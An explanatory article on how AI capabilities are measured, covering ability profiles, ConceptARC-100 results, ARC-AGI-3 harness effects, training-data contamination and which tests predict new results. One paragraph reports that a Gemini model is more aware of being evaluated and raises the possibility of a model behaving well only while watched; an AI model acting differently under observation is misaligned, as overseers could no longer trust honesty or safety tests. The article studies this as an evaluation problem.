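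In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) rated each Animal-AI task on several scales of demand, such as how far away the food was, and inferred a profile of abilities for each of 68 competition entries. A program that fails only when food is far away probably has a problem with distance, and one that fails whenever food is out of sight probably has a problem with hidden objects. The profile gives a probability of success for any combination of demands. Predictions for untested combinations assume that the abilities work together in the same way there.

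### New puzzles for familiar concepts

The original ConceptARC puzzles have been publicly available since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new ones. Each combines a layout of objects, a rule for selecting some of them and an action to perform on those objects. For example, "recolour everything inside the rectangle" and "remove everything inside the rectangle" differ only in the action.

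The team used the program to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles, with 100 for each concept instead of ten. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. An independent person named the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, which give ten chances to detect that a model is using the wrong rule.

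Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the individual test grids. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

The model solved some but not all of the ten grids in 70% of the puzzles. With the same overall success rate, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles if it had either found a perfect rule for each puzzle or failed completely, and in about 1% if its successes had been spread at random over all the grids.

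A shortcut that works for only some grids would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes in applying the right rules. A model that found every rule but got one grid in ten wrong at random would solve all ten in only 35% of puzzles. The model may also use different rules on different occasions, as often happened with the models that Beger and colleagues tested. Comparing the wrong grids with the ones a shortcut would produce could help distinguish these explanations. The team reports no human scores, so nobody knows how often people would get all ten right.

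The model did best on concepts that depend on position (83% for "center") and worst on those that need comparison or counting (36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count"). The counting score may be low partly because the puzzles show the number as coloured stripes laid over the grid.

To find out whether more examples would help, the team trained VARC, a small vision network with 18 million weights, directly on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58.3% of the puzzles and solved 77.4% of the individual test grids. The test grids were the same, so the difference came from the training examples. Pigeons also learned the general rule of matching only when they trained on many pictures. VARC's results aren't directly comparable with those of the language models, which had three demonstrations and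 no training on these puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B. They measured how often two puzzles with something in common produced more similar activity than two puzzles without it, where 50% is chance. In the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an action, such as recolouring, and 64.5% for those that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside". The effect of a shared action was almost as strong when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to group puzzles more by what the solver has to do than by the concept the designers intended. The team has not yet tested whether changing this activity changes the model's answers, so the activity may play no part in solving the puzzles.

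### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles of ARC with games. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told what the objects, rules or goal are, and has to work them out by experimenting. People can solve all the games. A score of 100% means a model completed every level in no more actions than people needed on their first try.

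*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on secret games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it saves from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between steps, and compresses the record when it gets too long. The table compares Astra's results under the two harnesses at four settings of reasoning effort.

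| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, 62.7% from the maximum and 99.9% from the high one. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 percentage points. More effort raised the score a great deal when the model could keep only notes, but hardly at all when it kept its reasoning.

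OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing long records tripled GPT-5.6's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

Human players remember their earlier thoughts. A model that loses its own is at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning the rules of a game, so the higher score is the better estimate of what Astra can do. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

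A model's share of the credit is harder to judge when the harness also supplies a method. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened and use it to plan. They reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, up from a verified score of 13.33% with the same weights. ARC Prize has not verified the new result, and the team replayed games with scores below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. Even so, much of the strategy belongs to the combination of model and harness, because the team decided in advance that the model should work by writing and testing programs.

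ARC Prize observed that Astra did something similar by itself. It described the games in logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Nobody has compared its reasoning with that of the human players, so its efficiency doesn't show that it learns the games in the same way they do.

### What a model has already seen

These tests are all meant to use cases unlike the training data, but outsiders rarely know what a large model's training data contained. Anyone can search ImageNet, the dataset used to train ResNet-50, for cats with elephant skin. A researcher testing a commercial language model can only make a puzzle new enough that an exact copy is unlikely to be in the training data. Even then, the model may produce the answer by combining similar questions from that data, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati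 calls "approximate retrieval".

Published tests also become training data for later models. The language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54.39% accuracy on the original ConceptARC and 31.18% on a new set of puzzles. Memorised answers could explain the gap, but the new puzzles may be harder.

Secret tests reduce this problem, although a company that runs its own model still receives the questions during the test. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reports in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* that the scores of openly available Chinese models fell by tens of percent overnight in 2026, when the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of language models, added many secret tasks. The drop may be evidence that those models had trained on the old questions, but many of the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, which alone could have lowered the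 scores.

Keeping test puzzles secret doesn't prevent a model from using shortcuts, because it can learn from public puzzles that the order of the numbers that represent colours is often useful, and then use it on puzzles it has never seen. A pre-release version of o3 solved 87.5% of 100 secret ARC puzzles, but the released model often stated unintended rules even on the simpler puzzles of ConceptARC.

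A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, describes the model as much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, with evidence on both sides about whether this changes its behaviour. This matters most in tests of honesty or caution, where a model could behave well only while it is being watched. Recognising an ARC puzzle does not give a model the answer, but it could prompt the model to use methods that it learned for ARC and would not use on the same problem in another form. An experimenter can check for this by presenting the same rule as, for example, a problem about arranging furniture.

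### Which tests have predicted new results

A test that reveals something general about a system should help predict how the system performs on other material. Macaques, for example, applied the categories they had learned to new pictures, including pictures of new kinds of object.

For language models, ability profiles have the most direct support. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales of demand and derived profiles for 15 models. They used the profiles to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. These predictions were better than those of programs trained directly on the question text, especially for tasks and benchmarks not used to fit them. However, a profile does not identify the steps a model takes, so two models with the same profile could reach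 their answers in different ways.

Models' scores on the original ConceptARC predicted their ranking on ConceptARC-100 fairly well, but not their accuracy. Someone could have relied on the old scores to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often a model would fail.

Besides testing invented alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell made similar changes to puzzles with grids of digits and to analogies between stories. In most cases the GPT models again lost more accuracy than people did, so the first result is less likely to have depended on some peculiarity of alphabets.

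The evidence that shape bias makes a network more robust is weaker. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained on repainted pictures was also more accurate on several kinds of distorted picture, which suggested that its shape bias was the cause. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* by training networks on different kinds of altered picture. They concluded that the variety of styles in the training pictures had improved the accuracy and that the shape bias was only a by-product.

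Controversial stimuli have separated models that ordinary pictures could not. But the images were designed to make those particular models disagree, and a model that predicts people's judgments of them may not do so for other unusual pictures.

Public scores on ARC-AGI-3 have been higher than scores on the secret games. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the secret one. Schema's scores come only from the public games, while both of Astra's come from the secret set, so Astra's are better evidence that a system can learn games it has not seen, at least when the same designers made the new games.
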